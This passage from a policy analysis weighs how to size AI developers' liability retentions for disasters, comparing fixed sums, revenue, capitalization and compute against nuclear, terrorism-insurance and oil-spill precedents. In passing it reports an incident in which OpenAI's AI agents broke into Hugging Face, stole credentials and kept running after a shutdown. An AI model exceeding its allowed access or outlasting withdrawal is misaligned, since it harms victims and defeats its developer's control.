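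The developer can object that it did not make the change and cannot recall the weights. Withdrawing a model is hard even inside one company. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything using the model family behind the attack, then found another version still running on July 29. But the developer chose to publish the weights, and it could have tested beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguards. A reasonable division would make the original developer responsible for harm that the unmodified model could also have caused, or that became possible after cheap and predictable changes. The modifier would be responsible for the rest, although it often could not pay.

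Two developers can also contribute to one disaster, for example if an attacker uses one company's model to find a weakness and another's to write the attack. Suppose the loss is $12 billion, each developer has a $5 billion retention, and a court finds developer A 90 percent responsible and developer B 10 percent.

| Rule | A pays ($ billion) | B pays ($ billion) | State pays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
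| Each owes a full retention | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Each owes its share of the loss, up to its retention | 5 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Both share one retention | 4.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

The nuclear policies work like the bottom row. If radioactive material escapes from several sites over days, months or longer and the releases together cause damage, the insurers treat them as one "common occurrence". Each policy pays in proportion to its limit, and ANI pays no more in total than its maximum for one event. This protects an insurer from having to pay on many policies at once. Applied to developers, the same rule would reduce each one's exposure whenever others were also to blame. On the exponential curve used earlier, halving a developer's exposure from $50 billion to $25 billion cuts its yearly safety spending from $230 million to $161 million. The middle row keeps more of the incentive to spend on safety without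 charging B $5 billion for a small part in the loss, but a court has to be able to work out the percentages.

The Hugging Face case suggests how hard that would be. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20, after the two companies compared stolen credentials and found OpenAI's server name in Hugging Face's investigation. Some of the agents' activity had gone through the Modal customer's application, so evidence from the victim alone could have pointed to the wrong company. A developer that kept no logs might avoid paying its retention. To prevent that, a statute could require logs and presume responsibility when a developer cannot produce them.

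### Harm that takes years to appear

When harm continues for years, a developer can pay more if losses are counted annually than if they are treated as one event. Suppose a model writes code with a hidden weakness, and criminals exploit it for five years, causing $2 billion of damage each year. With a $5 billion annual retention, the developer pays all $10 billion. If the law treats the weakness as one event, the developer pays $5 billion and the state pays the other $5 billion.

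The warning rule gives a result between these. If the developer learned of the weakness after two years and kept selling the model unchanged, it would pay $4 billion for the first event and $5 billion for the next, and the state would pay the remaining $1 billion. If it withdrew the model and warned its customers, damage from old code would still count as part of the first event.

The law also needs a deadline for claims. The model nuclear policy allows claims for two years after the policy ends, while ANI has described ten years. A short deadline lets the developer recover its collateral sooner, but victims of later damage get nothing from the private layer. The 30 days allowed for an orbital launch would be far too short for damage caused by insecure code.

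### Refilling and indexing the retention

After a disaster, the developer may have spent the money it needed to cover its retention. For nuclear reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies* requires an owner whose insurance has been reduced by a payment to promptly ask its insurers to restore the full amount. If the insurers have not done so within 90 days, the NRC may order the owner to provide the protection in another form.

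Ninety days to refill collateral could be too long for AI developers. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet two days after it finished its July fixes. A developer that had just paid out all its collateral could cause another disaster within the ninety days, with nothing set aside for victims. The law could forbid it to run the model until it had refilled the collateral, but businesses that relied on the model would then press the government for an exception.

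Spreading payments over time would make repeated retentions easier to afford. Under the 1977 form of the nuclear pool's policy, still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix I*, an owner charged for several accidents pays at most twice the single-accident amount in one year and the rest later. A developer that owed $12 billion for four disasters and paid no more than $5 billion a year would need three years. The state could advance the money to victims, as the nuclear scheme allows, but it would lose money if the developer went bankrupt before repaying it.

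A retention fixed in dollars also shrinks in real terms as prices rise. This has happened to the $500 million ceiling on required launch insurance, which would have been about $1 billion by 2017 if it had grown at the same rate as the federal layer above it. Prices have risen roughly ninefold since the $5 million threshold for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence was set in 1968. Without indexing, the $1 billion in the AI definitions would lose almost half its value in 20 years at 3 percent inflation.

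## Fixed sum, revenue, capitalization or compute

Indexing a retention to prices would not keep it in proportion to companies that grow as fast as AI developers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express. A $1 billion retention would have been 24 times its yearly revenue in 2023 and less than a quarter of it two years later. Lawmakers could instead tie the retention to a quantity that grows with the company, known here as a scaling base. The main candidates are revenue, capitalization (the total value of a company's shares) and computing power.

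| Test | Fixed sum | Revenue | Capitalization | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to potential harm | Same for every developer | Loose; misses free and unreleased models | Very loose | Loose, and weaker as methods improve |
| Ability to pay | Ignores it | Fair | Good before a disaster, poor after one | Poor |
| Ease of verification | Nothing to measure | Audited accounts, but hard in mixed businesses | Easy if listed, hard if private | Needs the developer's own records |
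| Room for manipulation | Splitting the company | Moving revenue between products | Timing and terms of funding rounds | Distillation, splitting up training |
| Stability | High, but inflation erodes it | Fair, with a lag | Low | Jumps with each large model |
| Effect on new entrants | Harshest | Mild | Mild, unless investors are optimistic | Hard on firms that train before they earn |

Revenue is the most practical base for companies that sell AI, mainly because auditors already check it. It works badly for companies that give AI away.

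### Revenue and its lag

Suppose the law set the retention at 20 percent of revenue, the rate that TRIA applies to insurers' premiums. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the result depends mostly on which months count. Press reports put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $65 billion in July 2026. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts the third quarter alone at $17 billion. Those figures produce six different retentions:

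| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Revenue ($ billion) | 20% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | 35.3 | 7.1 |
| Run rate, July 2026 | 65 | 13 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | 68 | 13.6 |

TRIA sets an insurer's deductible from its premiums in the previous calendar year. If an AI backstop used the previous year's revenue in the same way, a disaster in July 2026 would have cost Anthropic at most $0.9 billion, about a fourteenth of the retention implied by that month's run rate. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, 2026 revenue will total about $50 billion, and the retention will rise from $0.9 billion to $10 billion on January 1, 2027. The lag does little harm in the terrorism program because insurers' premiums grow slowly.

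A run rate removes most of the lag, but it has no standard definition, and one good month can inflate it. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October left its run rate blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Quarterly revenue is a better compromise, since listed companies have to publish it. The law could use total revenue for the last four quarters or four times the latest quarter's revenue, whichever is larger.

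Taking the larger figure would also limit how far the retention falls after a disaster. Suppose customers left and Anthropic's quarterly revenue fell from $17 billion to $5 billion. Four times the latest quarter would be only $20 billion, but the last four quarters would still total about $38 billion. A retention of 20 percent of revenue would then be $7.7 billion for a second disaster, instead of $4 billion.

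Developers would have some control over a retention based on revenue. When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may be able to record either the customer's full payment or only its own share, depending on the contract. If customers pay $10 billion and the cloud company keeps a fifth, the developer's revenue is $10 billion or $8 billion, and a 20 percent retention is $2 billion or $1.6 billion. A statute could prevent this by basing the retention on what the final customer pays.

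Revenue is somewhat related to harm from ordinary use, because a developer with more paying customers has more places where a defect can do damage. But it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model still in testing is, and the main model in the attack on Hugging Face had generated no revenue.

### Free models and mixed businesses

Alphabet and Meta earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising. For a company with $400 billion of revenue, $20 billion of it from selling access to its AI models, a retention set at 10 percent of revenue would be $40 billion if all revenue counts and $2 billion if only AI sales count. Counting all revenue is easy to verify and reflects what the company can pay, but a rival with the same AI sales and no other business would have a retention of only $2 billion. Counting only AI sales gives the company a reason to bundle its models into office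 software or a phone plan and record the income there.

The law could value use that nobody pays for directly at the price outside customers pay. Suppose the company's search engine and office software run 1,000 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month through its model, and it charges outside customers $2 per million tokens. Its own use would be worth $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and would add $2.4 billion to a 10 percent retention. To reduce that amount, the company would have to cut its price to outside customers.

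Setting the retention as a percentage of revenue alone doesn't work for a developer that publishes its model's weights. The developer cannot count how much other people use the model, and it may earn nothing while companies that host the model earn a good deal. Its retention would then be zero, and the state would pay from the first dollar. Charging the hosts would raise some money, but attackers who run the model on their own machines pay no host. Any percentage of revenue therefore needs a minimum amount.

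### What a share price adds

A retention based on capitalization would reach developers that have raised a lot of money but have little to sell. If investors valued a startup at $30 billion before its first product, it would owe nothing under a revenue rule and $300 million under a rule set at 1 percent of capitalization.

For Anthropic, that 1 percent would have changed a great deal. Kahawatungu relays a CNBC report that a private funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, which would have made the retention $9.7 billion. In November, according to Gulf News, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, about $2 trillion at the first trade and about $1.75 trillion at the close. The retention would have gone from $15 billion to $20 billion to $17.5 billion within two days, although the models were no more or less dangerous. Those values include employees'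 share options and restricted shares. Other estimates put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, probably because they leave such shares out, so the statute would have to define which shares count.

Averaging the share price over a year would smooth these swings for a listed company. A private company has no daily price, only the price its latest investors paid. Those investors often get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being repaid first, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate the company's value. A developer could also keep its retention down by delaying a funding round or by borrowing through notes that later convert into shares.

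The valuation date matters even more. If the law valued the company when victims collected, an 80 percent fall in its shares would cut a $15 billion retention to $3 billion. For a $40 billion disaster, the state's bill would rise from $25 billion to $37 billion, assuming no insurance. The developer would owe less after a worse disaster. Using the average share price over the year before the disaster avoids this, but the company would still have to raise the money at the lower price. A bad year for technology stocks would also lower every developer's retention at once.

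### Counting computing power

Compute is attractive because a developer uses it before releasing a model or earning anything, so a compute rule also reaches developers of free models. But the leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. A regulator could demand the records and compare them with cloud bills or chip inventories, and would need to do so every year.

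It would also have to decide which calculations count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute the developer uses on the way to the final system, partly to close a loophole created by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the large model took 10^27 operations (individual calculations) to train and the small one took 2 × 10^25. At $1 billion for every 10^26 operations, the retention is $200 million if only the small model's training counts and $10.2 billion if both count. If the developer makes ten small models from the same large one, counting the large one ten times would make no sense. The paper notes that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models rather than single models, which would avoid the repeated counting.

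Even an accurate count of training compute would be a weak guide to what a model can do, because training methods improve. Suppose the retention is proportional to compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If a model has a $10 billion retention this year, an equally capable model would have a $3.3 billion retention next year and a $1.1 billion one the year after. Trout's proposal to measure effective compute would correct for this, but someone would have to estimate the correction.

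The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the capabilities and dangers of AI systems come from training, but also from their scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and from the compute used to run them. A thousand copies of a model working together may do things that one copy cannot. Rules based on a model's characteristics can go out of date quickly, so Carnegie proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models. This reasoning favours a retention owed by the company as a whole, whichever base lawmakers choose.

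Spending on compute might be a better measure than operations. It covers training and use, and it appears in the accounts. Financial Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55 percent of its revenue. A developer that gives its models away also spends on compute. But a company that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years and would report less than one that rents them. Safety testing also uses compute, so a developer that tested more would owe a larger retention.

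### Thresholds in AI laws

AI laws already use revenue and compute to decide who is covered, but not how much anybody owes. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

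Measurement errors matter much less for a threshold than for a retention that scales with compute. A developer that misstates its compute by 30 percent will usually stay on the same side of 10^26, but a retention proportional to compute would change by 30 percent. Existing compute thresholds therefore don't show that regulators could run a retention tied to compute.

California's revenue test has the same lag as TRIA's. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have avoided the heavier duties all year because its 2024 revenue was $386 million, even though its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion. Thresholds also create cliffs. If a backstop used California's $500 million test and set a $500 million retention, a company that had just crossed the threshold would be liable for losses up to a full year's revenue.

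The closest precedent for a sliding amount is the European fine on providers of general-purpose models, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to all of the provider's revenue, including revenue from products unrelated to AI.

Lawmakers have preferred to define harm by fixed amounts. The $1 billion and 50-casualty thresholds in SB 53 and Anthropic's draft bill apply equally to a startup and to Alphabet. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, so a backstop bill would not have to fit an existing one.

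Friedman would base each rival's share of what a failed firm cannot pay on riskiness, estimated from compute, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI products. He takes the idea of combining measures from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks using formulas that mix financial and risk measures. His shorter account, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only compute and revenue. Leaving out parameter count seems sensible, since he himself warns that a rule based on a fixed number of parameters could miss new designs that become dangerous at smaller sizes.

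He gives no weights. With equal weights on compute and revenue, a $10 billion bill for three rivals might divide like this:

| Rival | Share of revenue | Share of compute | Average | Pays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 6.5 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 22.5% | 2.25 |
| C (free models) | 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 1.25 |

Combining revenue and compute means that C pays something, and that a firm that hides half its compute lowers its bill by less than half. But the formula only divides the total bill, which has to be set separately. It also gives firms little reason to be careful, because improving safeguards reduces neither revenue nor compute. Friedman wants safer firms to pay less, but under this formula a firm would pay less only if it were smaller.

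### What an offshore driller must show

American oil-spill law started with a fixed sum and then switched to a scale based on potential harm. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required everyone responsible for an offshore facility to show proof of $150 million in financial responsibility, according to an amendment note on Justia. The Interior Department interpreted "offshore" broadly in a legal opinion, so facilities near the coast, which had never faced such a requirement, needed the same $150 million as a deepwater platform.

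Congress replaced the flat sum in 1996. The current statute, as FindLaw prints it, sets a minimum of $35 million in federal waters and $10 million closer to shore, and lets the president require up to $150 million where the risks justify it. It applies to facilities that could spill more than 1,000 barrels. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes* gives the amounts for federal waters:

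| Worst-case spill (barrels) | Required proof |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 up to 35,000 | $35 million |
| Over 35,000 up to 70,000 | $70 million |
| Over 70,000 up to 105,000 | $105 million |
| Over 105,000 | $150 million |

A well's worst case is four times the operator's estimate of the first 24 hours of uncontrolled flow, according to CustomsMobile's *How do I determine the worst case oil-spill discharge volume?*. A well that could release 15,000 barrels on the first day has a worst case of 60,000 barrels, and its operator must show $70 million. The requirement stops growing once the first day's flow passes 26,250 barrels. Four days of flow at the first day's rate is also low for a worst case, since the *Deepwater Horizon* well flowed for 87 days.

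Like other thresholds, the steps cause abrupt jumps, and one barrel above 35,000 doubles the requirement. But the rule also lets an operator who shows it can cover the full $150 million avoid calculating a worst case, which would suit AI. A company like Alphabet could similarly accept the maximum retention and avoid arguing over which of its revenue comes from AI.

The table sets the minimum for an ordinary facility, but the regulator can also move a facility with unusual risks up one or more levels, though never above $150 million, according to CustomsMobile's *How much OSFR must I demonstrate?* An operator with several facilities needs only the highest amount that applies to any one of them. Under the same rule, a developer with many models would have one retention sized to the riskiest, though a defect shared by several models could cause more damage than the riskiest model alone.

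The most an offshore operator must prove it can pay has been $150 million since 1990. This was twice the act's original $75 million cap on liability for damages, and liability for cleanup costs was unlimited. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) raised the cap for inflation from $137.7 million to $167.8 million, so the cap on damages alone now exceeds the $150 million.

Liability limits for ships rise with the size of the vessel, which makes them closer to a percentage of revenue than to a fixed sum. For most vessels other than tankers, the version of the rules on CustomsMobile sets the limit at $1,300 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume) or $1,076,000, whichever is greater. The same rules set a general limit of about $726 million for deepwater oil ports but about $110 million for one named port in Louisiana, so exceptions can also favour the operator. If an AI regulator could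 lower retentions case by case, other developers would ask for the same treatment.

### A schedule with a floor and a cap

The following schedule is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of the right ones. The first-loss layer is 10 percent of a developer's AI revenue over the last four quarters, but at least $500 million and at most $20 billion. The floor is about what specialist insurers might sell for AI catastrophes, and the cap is about the most insurance that Trout thinks any company holds. With Y for AI revenue in billions of dollars, the layer is

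max(0.5, min(20, 0.1 × Y))

| AI revenue ($ billion) | 10% of revenue | Layer ($ billion) | Layer as share of revenue | State pays in a $40 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 20 | 8% | 20 |
| 65 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10% | 33.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 17% | 39.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 39.5 |

The percentage affects the size of a developer's layer only when its revenue is between $5 billion and $200 billion. Developers below that range have a $500 million layer, and those above it have a $20 billion layer. A company like Anthropic would fall within the range, with a layer of $6.5 billion if the law used its run rate or $3.5 billion if it used revenue for the twelve months to September.

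The state's share of the $40 billion loss varies by $19.5 billion depending on which developer caused it. Because the layer is tied to ability to pay, the public carries more of the risk from small developers, whether or not their models are less dangerous.

### If compute or a modelled loss sets the layer

The layer could also be set by compute, at $1 billion for every 10^26 training operations, with the same floor and cap. Or the regulator could model each developer's losses, as the FAA does for rockets, and set the layer at the modelled loss or the revenue amount, whichever is larger. The compute figures and modelled losses in this table are invented. The developer with no revenue publishes its model weights.

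| AI revenue ($ billion) | Layer by revenue ($ billion) | Compute (10^26 operations) | Layer by compute ($ billion) | Modelled loss ($ billion) | Layer with modelled override ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 65 | 6.5 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The open-weight developer's layer changes most, rising from $500 million under the revenue rule to $5 billion under the compute rule and $8 billion under the modelled-loss rule. If the developer has only $1 billion, it will need a richer guarantor to meet either of the higher figures. Alternatively, it could keep the weights private and sell access, which would bring in revenue and probably lower its modelled loss, because it could withdraw the model after an accident. If $8 billion is about right, the developer should not publish weights that could cause losses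 it cannot cover, but if the true figure is $200 million, the rule has needlessly blocked a useful free product.

The developer with $3 billion of revenue would have to cover losses equal to a full year's income. It might manage that if its investors were willing, but the same error in the model would affect it much more than the largest developer, whose layer is at the cap either way.

An override that could also lower the layer would help the largest developer, whose layer would fall from $20 billion to $12 billion. The state's bill in the $40 billion disaster would rise from $20 billion to $28 billion. A developer with $250 billion of revenue can also afford the best experts to argue for a low estimate. Oil regulators avoid that dispute because they can only raise an operator's amount above the table.

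Adjusting the revenue amount in coarse steps would reduce the need to model and defend a precise loss. For example, the regulator might double the amount for a developer whose models look more dangerous than its size suggests, which would raise the $65 billion developer's layer from $6.5 billion to $13 billion. Doubling would add little to the open-weight developer's layer, since twice the floor is still only $1 billion. For developers without revenue, lawmakers would have to use compute or a modelled loss, or accept that the state carries nearly the whole risk.

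### Splitting the layer between retention and insurance

How the schedule's layer divides depends on what insurers will sell. Suppose a developer may insure up to half of its layer, and the market offers each developer at most $500 million of cover. If a mutual later offered up to $5 billion, the split would change:

| AI revenue ($ billion) | Layer ($ billion) | Insured / retained, $500 million available | Insured / retained, $5 billion available |
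|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20 | 0.5 / 19.5 | 5 / 15 |
| 65 | 6.5 | 0.5 / 6 | 3.25 / 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, $250 million of cover costs $15 million to $25 million a year. The developer with $3 billion in revenue would pay less than 1 percent of it, while the developer without revenue would have to raise the premium from investors. Insurers would probably want the developer to keep the first part of the loss even if the law did not require it, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists deductibles and copayments among the tools insurers use to keep customers careful.

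More insurance could make the $65 billion developer less careful. With a $6 billion retention, it spends about $18 million a year on safety in the exponential model, ignoring any effect of premiums. With the $3.25 billion retention, it spends nothing, even if premiums reflect half of any change in its risk. Lawmakers could avoid this by holding the retention at $6 billion and letting new insurance cover losses above it. With $5 billion from a mutual, the attachment point would then rise to $11 billion.

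The insured part may also be smaller than it appears. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurance may not cover liabilities from autonomous AI, and says it is unclear whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. If a policy excluded the loss, the developer would have to pay the insurer's part as well, unless the statute required the state to pay it. Requiring the state to pay would give developers a reason to buy policies with many exclusions.

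### The best case for one fixed sum

In the accident model, a disaster does the same harm whatever the size of the developer that causes it, and size matters only as a limit on what the developer can pay. Scaling the layer down for smaller developers therefore weakens their incentives even though the danger is no smaller. On the exponential curve, a developer that bears a $6.5 billion layer itself spends $26 million a year on safety and has a 1.5 percent yearly chance of disaster. With a $20 billion layer, it spends $139 million and the chance is 0.5 percent. Counting both safety spending and expected losses, the lower layer costs society about $930 million more a year.

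If the leading developers could all pay $20 billion, as most of them now probably can, a sliding scale would only reduce what some of them owe, without saving any of them from ruin. A fixed $20 billion for every developer above a compute threshold would remove the need to separate AI revenue from advertising or to decide which month's revenue counts. The regulator would only have to check that each developer could pay. A mutual could sell every member the same policy, and the Treasury would know its attachment point in advance, whichever developer's model failed.

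Setting the layer as a percentage of AI revenue also acts as a tax on growth. If posting collateral costs 8 percent of the amount posted per year, as in the earlier example, each extra $1 billion of AI revenue adds $100 million to the layer and $8 million to the developer's yearly costs. This is equivalent to a 0.8 percent tax on new revenue between $5 billion and $200 billion, which is modest but does nothing to encourage the developer to take care.

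A fixed sum becomes outdated, as the oil-spill ceiling did, unless the statute indexes it or requires Congress to review it. It also needs a sharp boundary. A developer just below the compute threshold would owe nothing and one just above it would owe $20 billion, so developers would have a strong incentive to stay below the threshold or hide part of their training. Phasing the sum in as compute rises would make the jump less abrupt, but a long phase-in is effectively a sliding scale.

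The fixed sum suits a frontier of a few very rich companies much better than a wider one. If distillation or cheaper training let a company with $1 billion build a model as dangerous as the leaders' models, a $20 billion requirement would either keep that company out or, if nobody checked in advance that it had the money, leave its incentives unchanged.
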